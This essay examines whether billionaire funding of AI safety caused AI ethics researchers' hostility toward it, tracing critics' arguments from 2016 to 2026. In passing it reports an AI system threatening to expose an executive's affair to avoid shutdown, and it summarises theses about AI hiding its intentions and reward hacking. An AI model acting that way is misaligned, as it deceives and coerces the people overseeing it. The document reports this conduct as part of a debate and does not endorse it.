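# How AI safety's tech-elite funding shaped AI ethics researchers' hostility toward it

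## AI safety, AI ethics and the question of what divided them

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who want to prevent harm from artificial intelligence but have often been on bad terms. People in AI safety try to keep advanced AI under human control and to prevent catastrophe. People in AI ethics study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and ask who holds power over the technology. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms were synonyms until 2022, when he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and learned that the two groups "despise each other".

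The hostility and lack of cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics are lopsided. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes with AI safety, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Many of the critics describe AI safety as an elite, speculative project that technology billionaires pay for and that suits the industry. It is harder to tell whether those ties caused the hostility, because the same critics also disagree with AI safety about what AI can do and might have objected whoever was paying.

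### Where each community began

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is AI safety's oldest organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then came to fear that such a system would endanger humanity, and the institute moved to Silicon Valley and began working on that danger instead. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-run prospects, and wrote *Superintelligence*, for years the standard book on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.

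As Häggström outlines it, their argument is that people could build a machine far better than any human at the mental skills that matter for taking over the world, that this could happen fairly soon, and that unless its makers align its goals with human values, the machine may develop other goals and put them first. Two theses support the last premise. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant system could have a goal as pointless as making more paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, nearly every final goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, gather resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them.

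AI safety researchers later turned this philosophy into engineering. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit this change to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It set out five technical tasks, including preventing "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted, and supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

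AI ethics had no comparable founders. It grew out of worry about software that already helped to decide who got a loan or parole. The field's main conference, the Association for Computing Machinery's ACM FAccT, still lists credit, insurance, healthcare and immigration among the decisions at issue. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning had been running for over four years when ACM FAccT (2018) announced its first full meeting. The meeting, at New York University's law school, was for more than 450 computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers and others. The conference took its present name straight after the 2020 meeting (ACM FAccT, *Sponsors and Supporters*). Roytburg and Miller trace the field's ideas to critical theory and to science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology get made.

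These backgrounds lead people to look for different faults in the same system. For example, if a hiring program turned down qualified women, an AI safety researcher would tend to suspect a badly specified objective. An AI ethics researcher would ask about the company's past hiring, which supplied the data, and about who decided to automate the choice and who can appeal it.

### Effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism

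Much early AI safety thinking took place in the rationalist community, the circle around the forum LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writings. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, became a main source of the field's money and recruits. Bostrom's institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermism leads easily to concern about AI because, if the number of people yet to be born is vast, almost nothing matters more than reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

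People can work on AI safety without being longtermists. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) list the belief that all safety researchers are committed longtermists as one of the oversimplified stories that persist because the two fields avoid each other. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has lost enthusiasm for using it in public. Someone who expects dangerous AI within years can justify safety work by the danger to people alive today.

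### Chronology, 2000 to 2026

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, the year Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened, and held its first Singularity Summit in 2006 with money from the investor Peter Thiel. It became MIRI in January 2013. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. The conference that became FAccT first met in February 2018, and a sister conference on AI, ethics and society began the same year. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru published an article attacking EA's influence on AI safety. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, issued an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. A statement on AI and extinction followed in May. MIRI announced in January 2024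 that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. In April 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on the ideologies they see behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Late that year, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. As of December 2026, MIRI wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem.

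### Are there two camps at all?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that opinions on AI vary too widely to fit two camps. In the usual picture, ethics people care about social harms, think the excitement over AI is unjustified and reject effective altruism, while safety people care about extinction, treat it as a technical problem and believe the excitement. But people also disagree about whether intelligence is a measurable quantity, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous. Their answers may correlate with their camp, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype, and both the political left and right include people who believe AI could become uncontrollable and people who doubt it.

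Bristow and colleagues point out that the labels themselves cause offence. Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, so it is odd to contrast it with "ethics". Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it harms. The subject is sensitive enough that the three authors withheld some of their references and did not name anyone who had commented on their drafts.

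Other observers count more than two groups. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes three, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, also rejects the idea of two opposing sides. Häggström adds a third group, the accelerationists, who fear that caution and regulation will slow AI down, and notes that each pairing of two groups against the third has had its proponents. At a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell argued together against two speakers from AI safety. Häggström himself would pair ethics with safety against the accelerationists, while Torres groups safety with acceleration.

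Emily Bender, a linguist and a leading critic of AI safety, has a different complaint. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished, she called talk of a "schism" ahistorical. The chronology supports her. A schism splits a group that was once united, but these two communities grew up separately, around different problems, and most of their members were never partners. Two fields with separate origins might be expected to ignore each other, and mostly they do, so the open attacks need explaining.

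The objection that the divide is "not binary" is convincing about researchers' beliefs but less so about who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the co-authorship ties they measured were between authors in the same category, and even Bristow and colleagues, in the short version of their paper, write of "two overlapping communities". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh keep the two-way split as a practical assumption, which is reasonable as long as nobody infers a person's opinions from the label.

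### What "AI safety" ought to mean

People also disagree about what "safety" means, and the outcome affects who gets grants and whom governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophes from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many people in AI safety would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but speak and act as if the Catastrophic Conception were true.

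They prefer the Safety Conception for two reasons. First, it better explains what unites the field, since most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Second, the broad definition should reduce more harm, because a community that judges every project on its merits will not rule out useful ones in advance. They respond to the worry that catastrophic risk would then be neglected by saying that it would keep its priority wherever it deserved it, though they suspect it often would not deserve it. The second argument assumes that a field can sensibly rank such different harms, which is close to what the two communities disagree about.

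If funders and companies adopted the proposal, AI companies would stop running separate ethics and safety teams, and work on bias would appear at the same conferences as work on deception by AI systems. The proposal still wouldn't cover all of AI ethics, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about legitimate power, and about justice for people AI has already harmed, are often not about reducing harm.

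Here, "AI safety" means the community that grew up around controlling advanced AI and preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would prefer a broader definition, but this is the community the critics attacked. "AI ethics" means the community that grew up around present harms and power. Some people belong to both, and accelerationists belong to neither.

### Four possible causes

AI safety's donors, its social networks, its membership and a disagreement about AI could each have caused the hostility. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it simplistic to attribute the divide solely to financial interests and competition, but grants that both contribute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding or differences between the communities may be the main driver of what they call radical confrontation (direct efforts to discredit the other side), but they did not test this. Testing these explanations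 against each other would require predictions on which they differ.

One explanation for the hostility is tech-elite patronage, meaning AI safety's reliance on money, jobs and endorsement from technology billionaires and companies. Thiel was an early patron, and Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is a later one. If patronage was the main cause, critics should have named the donors early on. They should also treat independently funded researchers more gently than donor-funded ones who make the same claims, and soften when advocates break with the industry, as MIRI has done by demanding a halt. A critic's mention of a billionaire is only weak evidence for this explanation, since anyone who already thinks the risk is imaginary has good reason to ask who pays to publicise it. If the earliest attacks didn't mention donors, that would be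 stronger evidence against it.

Separate social networks could have caused the hostility even without tech-elite funding. Bristow and colleagues observe that the AI safety and AI ethics communities have different norms and in many cases have had little real contact, so they talk past each other and animosity grows more easily. If this explanation is right, hostility should be strongest between people with no colleagues in common, and researchers who work with both communities should be less hostile, whoever funds them. Complaints should focus on closed circles, such as private forums, shared workplaces, and friends who cite and hire one another.

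The hostility may also stem from who belongs to AI safety. In the grievances that Bristow and colleagues collected, critics describe its members as mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds who overlook harms to minorities. If membership was the main cause, critics should be less hostile to safety groups with a broader membership, even when those groups have the same donors and beliefs as other safety groups. This explanation is hard to separate from disagreement, because differences in background and privilege may produce some of the difference in values.

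The disagreement is partly factual. People in AI safety generally think continued progress will eventually produce systems nobody can control, which people in AI ethics generally consider very unlikely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues call this arguably one of the root differences. They also identify a difference in values, over whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or attend first to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. If disagreement was the main cause of the hostility, critics should raise the same objections to safety researchers who have no tech-elite donors, and should keep raising them after safety advocates turn against the companies. A critic who came to believe in the risk should also change tone, even if the funding stayed the same.

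Häggström also treats whether existential risk is real as a core issue, and guesses at psychological reasons why AI ethics researchers deny it. These include a habit of mocking science fiction and a political tendency to see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. The guesses depend on Häggström's judgment that the critics' counterarguments are weak, which the critics would be unlikely to accept.

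The most common complaint is that attention to existential risk takes money, talent and concern away from AI's present harms. This distraction argument does not show whether critics objected to the donors or disagreed about the risk. A critic may believe it because rich donors have skewed the field, or because any sum is too much to spend on a danger the critic thinks does not exist. Belief and funding are also hard to separate, since donors who fear a catastrophe pay people who share the fear. The most useful cases are therefore those where one is present without the other, such as a professor on a university salary who comes to fear losing control of AI. The funding of AI ethics matters too. ACM FAccT has sponsors and a written policy on sponsorship, and if AI ethics drew on the same companies as AI safety, taking technology money cannot by itself explain the hostility.

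## What AI ethics researchers have said against AI safety, 2016 to 2026

AI ethics researchers have published five main objections to AI safety: that billionaires pay for it, that affluent white men dominate it, that its predictions are fantasy, that it neglects the harms AI already causes, and that it serves the companies its proponents say they fear. Whether this funding caused the hostility depends partly on which objections came first and how many would still apply without the donors.

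### Distraction and privilege, 2016

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied technology's social effects, made the earliest of the well-known attacks in June 2016. In a New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she noted that warnings about superintelligence from Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called the warnings hand-wringing that distracted from AI's actual problems, above all the sexism and racism in software that sorts and ranks people.

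Crawford's examples in the New York Times (2016) came from systems already in use. A program that has learned from photographs of mostly white people has more trouble recognising other faces. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had just found that a common program for predicting whether defendants would reoffend was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high risk, and twice as likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. Nobody outside the company behind it knew why, because the formula was a trade secret. In closing lines that Boing Boing quoted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificially intelligent apex predator, while for people who already face bias the threats are here.

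Crawford's remark about affluent white men is a jibe, but it is also a theory of why people hold these fears. In her account, people whom no algorithm has harmed are free to worry about an imaginary one. She mentions money only to show how much attention was going to what she saw as the wrong problem. She treats Musk as a famous voice, and does not discuss what he or anyone else might want in return for funding research.

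Four months later, Crawford took the argument to scientists in the journal *Nature*. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, she and the law professor Ryan Calo argued that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems (Crawford and Calo, 2016). The occasion was a White House report on the future of AI, which the government had published eight days earlier after holding four workshops around the country.

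The complaints about distraction and privilege were in print more than six years before any of the best-known critics made donors central to their case. This is evidence against the idea that donors provoked the original objections, but it is weaker than it looks, because AI safety's largest grants had yet to be made in 2016 and critics had less funding to point to. Crawford also wrote of people who "aren't dominant in elite Silicon Valley circles", so the criticism referred to AI safety's social connections from the beginning, though not to its funding.

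### Donors, 2022

Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google until the company fired her in December 2020, made money central to her criticism of AI safety. Wired published her article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt less than three weeks earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest funders.

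Gebru named seven billionaires who had committed significant sums to preventing an apocalypse caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They were Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Ben Delo. In her account, effective altruists decide that AGI is probably inevitable and that the task is to make it benevolent. Their careers service, 80,000 Hours, lists AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers, and grants for "community building" help recruit students at elite universities. Donors who share the belief pay for research groups and also for companies that try to build a safe AGI themselves. Musk and Thiel were among the founders who committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. She says OpenAI's release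 of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 set off a race to build bigger models, and that this race led to products that spread hate speech and disinformation.

Two of Gebru's examples show how close the donors were to industry and research. Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI executives founded in the name of safety, had raised $704 million, most of it from effective altruist billionaires. An upcoming safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, advertised Bankman-Fried's charity as a sponsor and offered $100,000 in best-paper awards, a sum Gebru had never seen in any academic discipline.

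Gebru's article also contains the other four objections. She describes effective altruists as overwhelmingly white and male, dismisses the apocalypse as hypothetical, objects to harm to marginalised groups now, and accuses the movement of speeding up the race it warns about. She connects these objections through money, and her key claim, stated without qualification, is that research priorities follow the funding. No other major text by a critic comes as close to stating the patronage explanation outright.

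The best-supported part of Gebru's account is that people who feared AGI helped fund companies that are building it. Her argument is weaker when she extends it from those companies to AI safety as a whole. A researcher can study reward hacking on a grant from Moskovitz without launching a product, and Gebru gives no example of a donor distorting a safety finding. She shows that the funding was large and came from people with a shared belief, but her evidence can't establish whether the same researchers would have worked on something else without it.

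### Effective altruists' replies to Gebru

Someone reposted the article on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, and suggested a database of "misinformation" about the movement in reputable news outlets. One commenter opposed the idea, mainly because they thought rebutting such pieces would waste effective altruists' time. They expected careful readers to see through "bad-faith hit-pieces" that used "the language of wokeism". The contempt in this exchange shows that hostility did not come only from Gebru's side, although a thread of three comments is too small to show how common the attitude was.

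Another commenter took the argument more seriously but thought Gebru was wrong to judge research by its funders. As this person read her, Gebru reasoned that because major investors in AI had also paid for safety research, the research must serve those investors' financial interests. The commenter granted that her earlier research made a good case about present harms, and recommended working on the problems she raised, such as the carbon footprint of training and the exploitation of workers who label data, as the best way to prove her wrong about who controlled the movement.

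The charge is partly fair. A finding can be true no matter who paid for it, and Gebru spends almost no space on whether AGI could escape control. But her main claim is about which questions a field chooses to study, and funding is a good explanation of that. The commenter also misread the motive she attributed to donors. She writes of an "ideology with billionaire adherents", which suggests that the donors sincerely hold it. Gebru and Émile Torres later developed this into the argument that AI safety's donors and the builders of AI share one family of beliefs, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL.

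### Fantasy and hype, 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models. Gebru had written the paper with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell had run Google's ethical AI team and, like Gebru, lost her job there. Gebru attributes both firings to the paper.

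Four months before the letter, Gebru had complained in Wired that AI companies were stripping out safety features instead of slowing down. She and her three co-authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had made some of them first, such as marking synthetic media so that people can tell it from the real thing. But in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations.

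*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, objects to the beliefs behind the Future of Life Institute's letter. It describes the institute as a longtermist organisation, broadly sympathetic to a future in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create trillions of digital people. It warns that exaggerating what automated systems can do leads the public to trust the output too much and to blame the machine for what its makers did. According to the summary on DAIR's website, the statement attributes the harms to the acts of people and corporations, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

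The donors came up mostly in the press coverage. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter set out priorities and a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI", and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people do not have. "Supporters" could mean donors or sympathisers. The reporters suggested the first meaning by adding that Musk's foundation was a major donor. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the foundation's 2021 contribution at about €3.5 million, the largest on the institute's list. Musk had also signed the letter, which made it easier to suspect his influence.

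The one-sentence statement on AI and extinction in May 2023 drew a harsher version of the hype charge, because executives of the leading AI companies had signed it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. This complaint, which does not depend on philanthropic funding, is that companies gain from such warnings. Warning of a product's terrifying power also advertises that power, and Baker argued that the warning draws regulators' attention away from exploited labour, stolen data and the energy that AI consumes.

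In July 2023, after two journalists had asked her about a schism between AI ethics and AI safety, Bender wrote a post rejecting the idea because the two had never been a single field. She already takes a side in her opening, which OODA Loop reproduced, describing one group as making "a lot of noise" about fears inspired by fantasies of all-powerful AI and the other as trying to address actual harms. The historical claim is sound, but it also helps her argument. A reader might ask what former colleagues owed each other after falling out, but if the groups were always separate, AI ethics has no rift to repair and no duty to treat AI safety as the other half of a debate.

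In August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote an essay for Scientific American listing the harms they wanted to discuss instead, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers. In the essay, which the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted as *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype*, they accused "AI doomers" of relying on junk research. They argued that policymakers should turn to scholarship on topics such as surveillance, policing and damage to the welfare state. Here the two fields are competing over whose research counts as evidence, and they would do so even if both had equally modest budgets.

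Complaints about who took part in the debate continued alongside complaints about hype. Gebru and Safiya Noble, who directs the Center on Race and Digital Justice, joined signatories from around the world in an open letter on the white-male-dominated debate over AI. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* reports that the signatories blamed technology executives and their public relations departments for deciding what the media count as a threat. They also wrote that AI systems had been used to discriminate against them, that technology companies had tried to silence them, and that harassment campaigns had targeted them. People with that experience have reasons unrelated, for the most part, to AI safety's grants for distrusting an industry's warnings about itself.

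### One con, two faces

Bender and Hanna (2025) brought earlier criticisms together in *The AI Con*, which argues that "AI" is a marketing term and that the excitement about it is a way of enriching a few companies. The book opens at the United States Senate in late 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked researchers, executives and campaigners for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone. The answers ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna regard such figures as fantasy presented as statistics. They contrast these figures with the case of Robert Williams, a black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020 because face recognition software had matched his driving licence to footage of somebody else's theft.

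This criticism rests on the claim that people automatically understand words by imagining the mind of whoever produced them. *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna's summary of their book, argues that a chatbot's text triggers this reflex even though there is no mind behind it, which makes the chatbot a parlour trick. Anyone who accepts this will reject AI safety's argument. On this view, a system that only produces plausible text has no goals to pursue, and people who warn about its goals have either been fooled by the trick or are helping to sell it.

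Bender and Hanna turn this disbelief into an accusation in *The AI Con*, where they call talk of p(doom) a "ruse" that keeps people in awe of the companies and too distracted to notice daily harms. They argue that utopian promises and doomsday warnings belong to the same sales pitch because both make the builders look godlike. A sympathetic review in net.wars, also titled *The AI Con* (2025), describes the promises and warnings as two sides of one coin, and KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, introduced an interview with the pair in almost the same words. Bender and Hanna allow that some salespeople seem to believe their own marketing, but what matters to them is that it sells.

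The first chapter of Bender and Hanna's book says little about donors. It mentions that Bankman-Fried led a $580 million investment in Anthropic, in a paragraph that also covers Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI. Gebru had cited him to show that effective altruism's philanthropy was steering research. Bender and Hanna cite him to show how much money was going into AI, and they don't distinguish safety donors from ordinary investors. Their summary does attack effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism by name, but it criticizes their ideas rather than their funding, calling them eugenicist in their origins and implications.

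The AI Now Institute, a research group that Crawford co-founded, reached a similar conclusion about effects in *The AGI Mythology*, also from 2025. It argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It says their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage people to adopt them, and feed the idea of an arms race with China. The evidence for the general claim is thin, consisting of an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and OpenAI's founding announcement, which mentioned both enormous benefits and enormous damage. The announcement shows a company using both promises and warnings to promote itself, but not that an outsider's warning had the same effect, which researchers have since tried to test.

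Many AI researchers shared the critics' doubts about AGI. AI Now points to an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. But thinking AGI unlikely with existing methods is a much weaker position than calling it a "fantasy". *“The AI Con” Con*, a hostile review of the book, compares reading it to travelling back to 2020, arguing that its picture of what AI can do was about right then but is now out of date. The reviewer has the stronger case on capabilities, since by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. This does not prove that a system could escape human control, but it removes the easiest reason for refusing to consider the question.

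### Two statements from 2026

Gebru's objection to general-purpose AI no longer relies on criticism of the donors. In *Frugal AI*, an interview for a series that AI Now helped to run before an international summit in India, Gebru (2026) objects to the attempt to build a "machine god" that does everything. She argues that such a system can never be safe because nobody has defined its task. In speech recognition, an engineer knows what should go in, what should come out and how the two relate, but ChatGPT can take any input and produce any output.

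Gebru's example is Whisper, OpenAI's model for both transcribing and translating speech. Older speech recognition made mistakes, but it didn't invent whole passages as Whisper does. In one error she mentions, a remark about a necklace became a story about a man with a knife who killed several people. Doctors have used Whisper to transcribe notes on patients, and without the recording, nobody can check the transcript. Gebru would rather see small organisations build tools for particular purposes and pool their resources. She praises Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that made language technology for its own community, as she had in *Wired* in 2022. She also says that after Meta announced a single model to translate two hundred languages, investors told small African language companies to shut down.

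The interview does not mention effective altruism or its billionaires. Its central argument is close to one that AI safety researchers make, since they too worry about powerful systems whose objectives nobody has managed to specify. They mostly respond by trying to specify the objective or supervise the system, while Gebru would not build it at all. In practice, that puts her closer to those in AI safety who want development to stop than either side is likely to admit.

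Three months later, Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted an hour-long podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to a panel on AI's existential threat recently hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong opponent of billionaires. They played clips and criticized them with a guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal. Most of their criticism concerned evidence. When Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down, Bender replied that Anthropic had done some interactive fiction with its chatbot. When the AI researcher David Krueger described rapid progress, Hanna objected that the usual tests have little validity outside the laboratory, including a coding test on which the best score had risen from 2% to 93.9% in under three years. Bender also thought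 artificial superintelligence would never happen.

Hanna also dismissed Krueger's statement that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code, and asked for evidence. Krueger was largely right. The criticism of tests is serious, and AI ethics researchers have done useful work on it, but here it led the hosts to dismiss a change that was visible outside any test.

The speakers also raised other objections from the past decade. They objected that the panel was all male and that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. Hanna argued that Krueger's talk of autonomous agents moved responsibility away from the officials and managers who decide what to connect such systems to. Maréchal said that effective altruists were putting large sums into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and that this encouraged progressives to ally with them against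 the technology right. Bender agreed that following the money would show that neither side represented most people on the planet. But they discussed the donors for only a minute or two, and the conversation was mainly about whether superintelligence is made up.

### Disagreement without hostility

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, shares many of Bender and Hanna's views but expresses them in a quite different tone. Its September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), rejects AGI and "longtermist abstractions" as a basis for policy. It argues that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both weaken the governance of AI, and the web version explains that neither addresses the real questions of responsibility. This is close to Bender and Hanna's view of the two extremes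 as sides of one coin. But the paper attributes "analytic weaknesses" to the positions it opposes, where Bender and Hanna see a con. It also states that AlgorithmWatch takes the long-term risks of highly powerful systems seriously, along with current ones.

By September 2025 anyone in the field could have known who funded AI safety, so knowing about the donors did not make hostility inevitable. The more telling difference between AlgorithmWatch and the American critics is their view of the risk itself. People who consider long-term danger a legitimate subject don't need to explain why others raise it. AlgorithmWatch also works far from Silicon Valley, and an organisation that wants to influence lawmakers has reason to be polite. One paper can't separate these influences, but it does show that an AI ethics group could reject the focus on AGI without treating the people who favour it as frauds.

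### The order of the objections

The table lists what the main texts object to.

| Text | Date | Objections made |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford in the New York Times | June 2016 | Neglect of present harms; members; the amount of money and attention |
| Crawford and Calo in *Nature* | October 2016 | Neglect of present harms |
| Gebru in Wired | November 2022 | Donors; members; predictions; neglect of present harms; service to industry |
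| Reply to the pause letter, published by DAIR | March 2023 | Predictions; neglect of present harms; hype; longtermist beliefs |
| Bender's "schism" post, via OODA Loop | July 2023 | Predictions; neglect of present harms |
| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | 2025 | Predictions; neglect of present harms; service to industry; the self-importance of people in power |
| Loi and colleagues for AlgorithmWatch | September 2025 | The focus on AGI; neglect of accountability |
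| Gebru, *Frugal AI* | February 2026 | The attempt to build general-purpose AI |
| Bender and Hanna, podcast | May 2026 | Predictions; neglect of present harms; members; money |

The earliest and most common objection, made in seven of the nine texts, is that AI safety neglects present harms. Disbelief in AI safety's predictions appears in five, beginning with Gebru's 2022 article. Donors are central only in that article, which appeared while Bankman-Fried's collapse was front-page news. Gebru mentioned the scandal and said that effective altruism's influence on AI research had received less attention. An editor would have wanted the donors in the article whatever her views, so their prominence there is weak evidence of how much they mattered to her before the scandal.

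It is hard to infer motives from published work because writers choose arguments they expect to persuade. A critic who resented AI safety's wealth might write about face recognition because envy would not persuade readers, and one who simply thought the risk absurd might write about billionaires because readers dislike them. Texts can show what people were willing to argue and when they first argued it. This can rule out some explanations, such as the idea that the FTX scandal led Crawford to start calling existential risk a distraction.

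The nine texts are also not independent of one another. According to the preface of Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Hanna were in the same group chat by April 2022, where they mocked the latest hype and discussed how to respond to it. Hanna and Baker worked at Gebru's institute, and Gebru's praise appears on the cover of the publisher's sample of *The AI Con*. Much of the best-known criticism after 2022 thus comes from one circle of friends and colleagues, several of whom had fallen out with Google. Friends who read and encourage one another tend to converge on the same arguments and tone, so we can't assume their views are typical of other researchers, such as those who study bias in lending software.

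### The objections without the donors

If the seven billionaires on Gebru's list had kept their money, and the people they funded had given the same warnings on university salaries, Gebru's article for *Wired* would lack its main argument. The reply to the pause letter would lose nothing, though Mitchell's remark to Reuters might be less forceful. *The AI Con* would lose a few lines about Bankman-Fried but keep its argument about language and imagined minds. The charge that AI safety serves industry would mostly stand, since it depends on companies profiting when AI seems menacing, which they can do without philanthropists. The complaint about AI safety's membership would stand in part. Affluent white men would probably still have been prominent, but Gebru's example of grants for recruiting at elite campuses suggests that the donors helped keep the membership narrow.

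Disagreement about AI therefore explains far more of the criticism's content than patronage does, but money can still give an objection its force. Crawford wrote about superintelligence because the fear of it had attracted millions of dollars, a string of conferences and the most famous entrepreneur in America, not because a few philosophers held that fear. If AI safety had been a poor and obscure movement, she might have thought it just as wrong and never said so. The distraction argument in particular requires a movement large enough to distract people, and the donors did a great deal to make AI safety that large.

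## The argument that AI safety's donors and AI builders share one ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres offer a theory of why the same billionaires fund both warnings about AGI and companies that try to build it. They argue that AI safety's donors and AI's builders belong to one movement and want the same future. If they are right, funding and disagreement about AI are barely separate causes of the rift, because the donors' money and the beliefs the critics reject come from the same movement.

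### Seven ideologies and a machine god

Gebru and Torres wanted to know which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They read the writings of leading figures, press investigations into who had funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds until people become "posthuman". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, describes the next three as variations on that hope. Extropians, the first organised transhumanists, added a libertarian belief in unlimited growth. Singularitarians expect an AI that improves itself to surpass humanity very quickly,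 and cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, and many of them concluded that AI was the most important subject to think about.

Longtermism contributes calculations that rank even a tiny reduction in extinction risk above almost any present harm. Nick Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. On that figure, lowering the probability of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive now.

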